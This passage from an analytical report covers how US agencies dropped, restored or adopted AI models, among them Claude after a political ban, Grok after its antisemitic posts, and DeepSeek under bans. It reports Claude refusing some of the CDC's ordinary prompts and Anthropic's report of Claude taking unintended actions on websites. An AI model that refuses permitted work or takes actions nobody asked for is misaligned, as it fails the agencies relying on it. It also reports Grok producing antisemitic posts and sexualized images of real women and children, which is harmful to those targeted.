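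For civilian agencies, the ban lasted about a month, until Lin's injunction of 26 March stopped the government from enforcing it. The government did not seek an emergency stay, and Lin found in August that it had been complying for more than five months. Nobody has published a count of the employees who got Claude back. By April, according to news reports that Lin cited, OMB was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos. NASA, which had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services after Trump's order, was already deploying Mythos. Agencies had dropped Claude on political instructions, but it became acceptable again once a new version had abilities they wanted.

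### Grok's adoption after its antisemitic posts

Grok is a useful comparison because agencies adopted it despite its offensive public posts. On 8 July 2025, the chatbot praised Hitler on Elon Musk's social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted other antisemitic remarks. Musk's company xAI deleted posts and apologized. It said that a faulty update to the code around the chatbot, not the underlying model, had made it echo extremist posts by users.

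On 14 July, six days after the posts, the Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million and similar ones with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Officials had probably chosen the four companies before the posts appeared, but they still had time to delay the announcement or explain why the failure did not matter to them.

Agencies had some reason to go ahead with Grok. If xAI's explanation was correct, the company could fix the problem by removing some code, without retraining the model. A government version of Grok also would not read and answer strangers' posts on X. But xAI, much like CrowdStrike a year earlier, had released a change to a widely used product without catching an obvious fault, which was a reason to ask how xAI tested its updates.

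GSA seems to have hesitated to offer Grok. WIRED reported in August 2025 that the agency had planned to offer it to the rest of the government but told staff to remove it shortly before announcing deals with other AI companies. Two employees believed the antisemitic posts were the reason, though GSA did not say so publicly. Later that month, WIRED published an internal email in which a senior GSA official told staff to restore Grok quickly and cited the White House. GSA announced its 42-cent deal for Grok in September.

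If those employees were right, this is the clearest known case of an agency holding back a frontier model because of its behaviour. The hold lasted only weeks, and political leaders appear to have ended it. GSA did not yet depend on Grok, so lock-in does not explain the reversal.

Grok drew new complaints in January 2026, when users of X got it to produce sexualized images of real women and of children, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, and on 12 January he announced that Grok would join GenAI.mil. Advocacy groups including Public Citizen urged OMB to stop agencies from using Grok. By September, Maven users also had access to Grok.

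Lin found that government customers had given Anthropic only positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the dispute over its limits. The Pentagon dropped Claude and expanded its use of Grok, which suggests it cared more about a vendor's terms than a model's public record. The comparison is imperfect because Grok's worst failures happened in a consumer product and the Pentagon may have tested its own version thoroughly, though it has not published any such tests.

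### Other restrictions on AI models

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a milder problem with Claude in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partner companies to make the model usable for the CDC's work, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The CDC accepted the fix and kept the model, as agencies had done with other software, though government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly against Anthropic.

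Early in 2025, the Navy and NASA told staff not to use models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Their main concerns were security and the company's origin, so the bans resemble the TikTok ban more than a response to a model's behaviour.

Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, after the government's export-control order, may also have affected agencies. An agency that reached either model through Anthropic's own service would have lost access along with everyone else. Claude models already installed on the Pentagon's systems would have kept running, because Anthropic could not shut them down. No agency has publicly described an interruption to its work. The government caused the shutdown, and agencies had no part in choosing it. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, reported that Hegseth responded to news of the restrictions by saying the Pentagon had been right to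 expel Anthropic.

Anthropic's October 2026 report on Claude's unintended actions gave agencies a more direct reason to act, since some of the affected websites were theirs. There is no public record of an agency suspending or restricting Claude in response. That is only weak evidence that none did, because agencies rarely announce when they stop using software. What the public knows about how civilian agencies removed Claude in February and March comes mostly from Anthropic's lawsuit.
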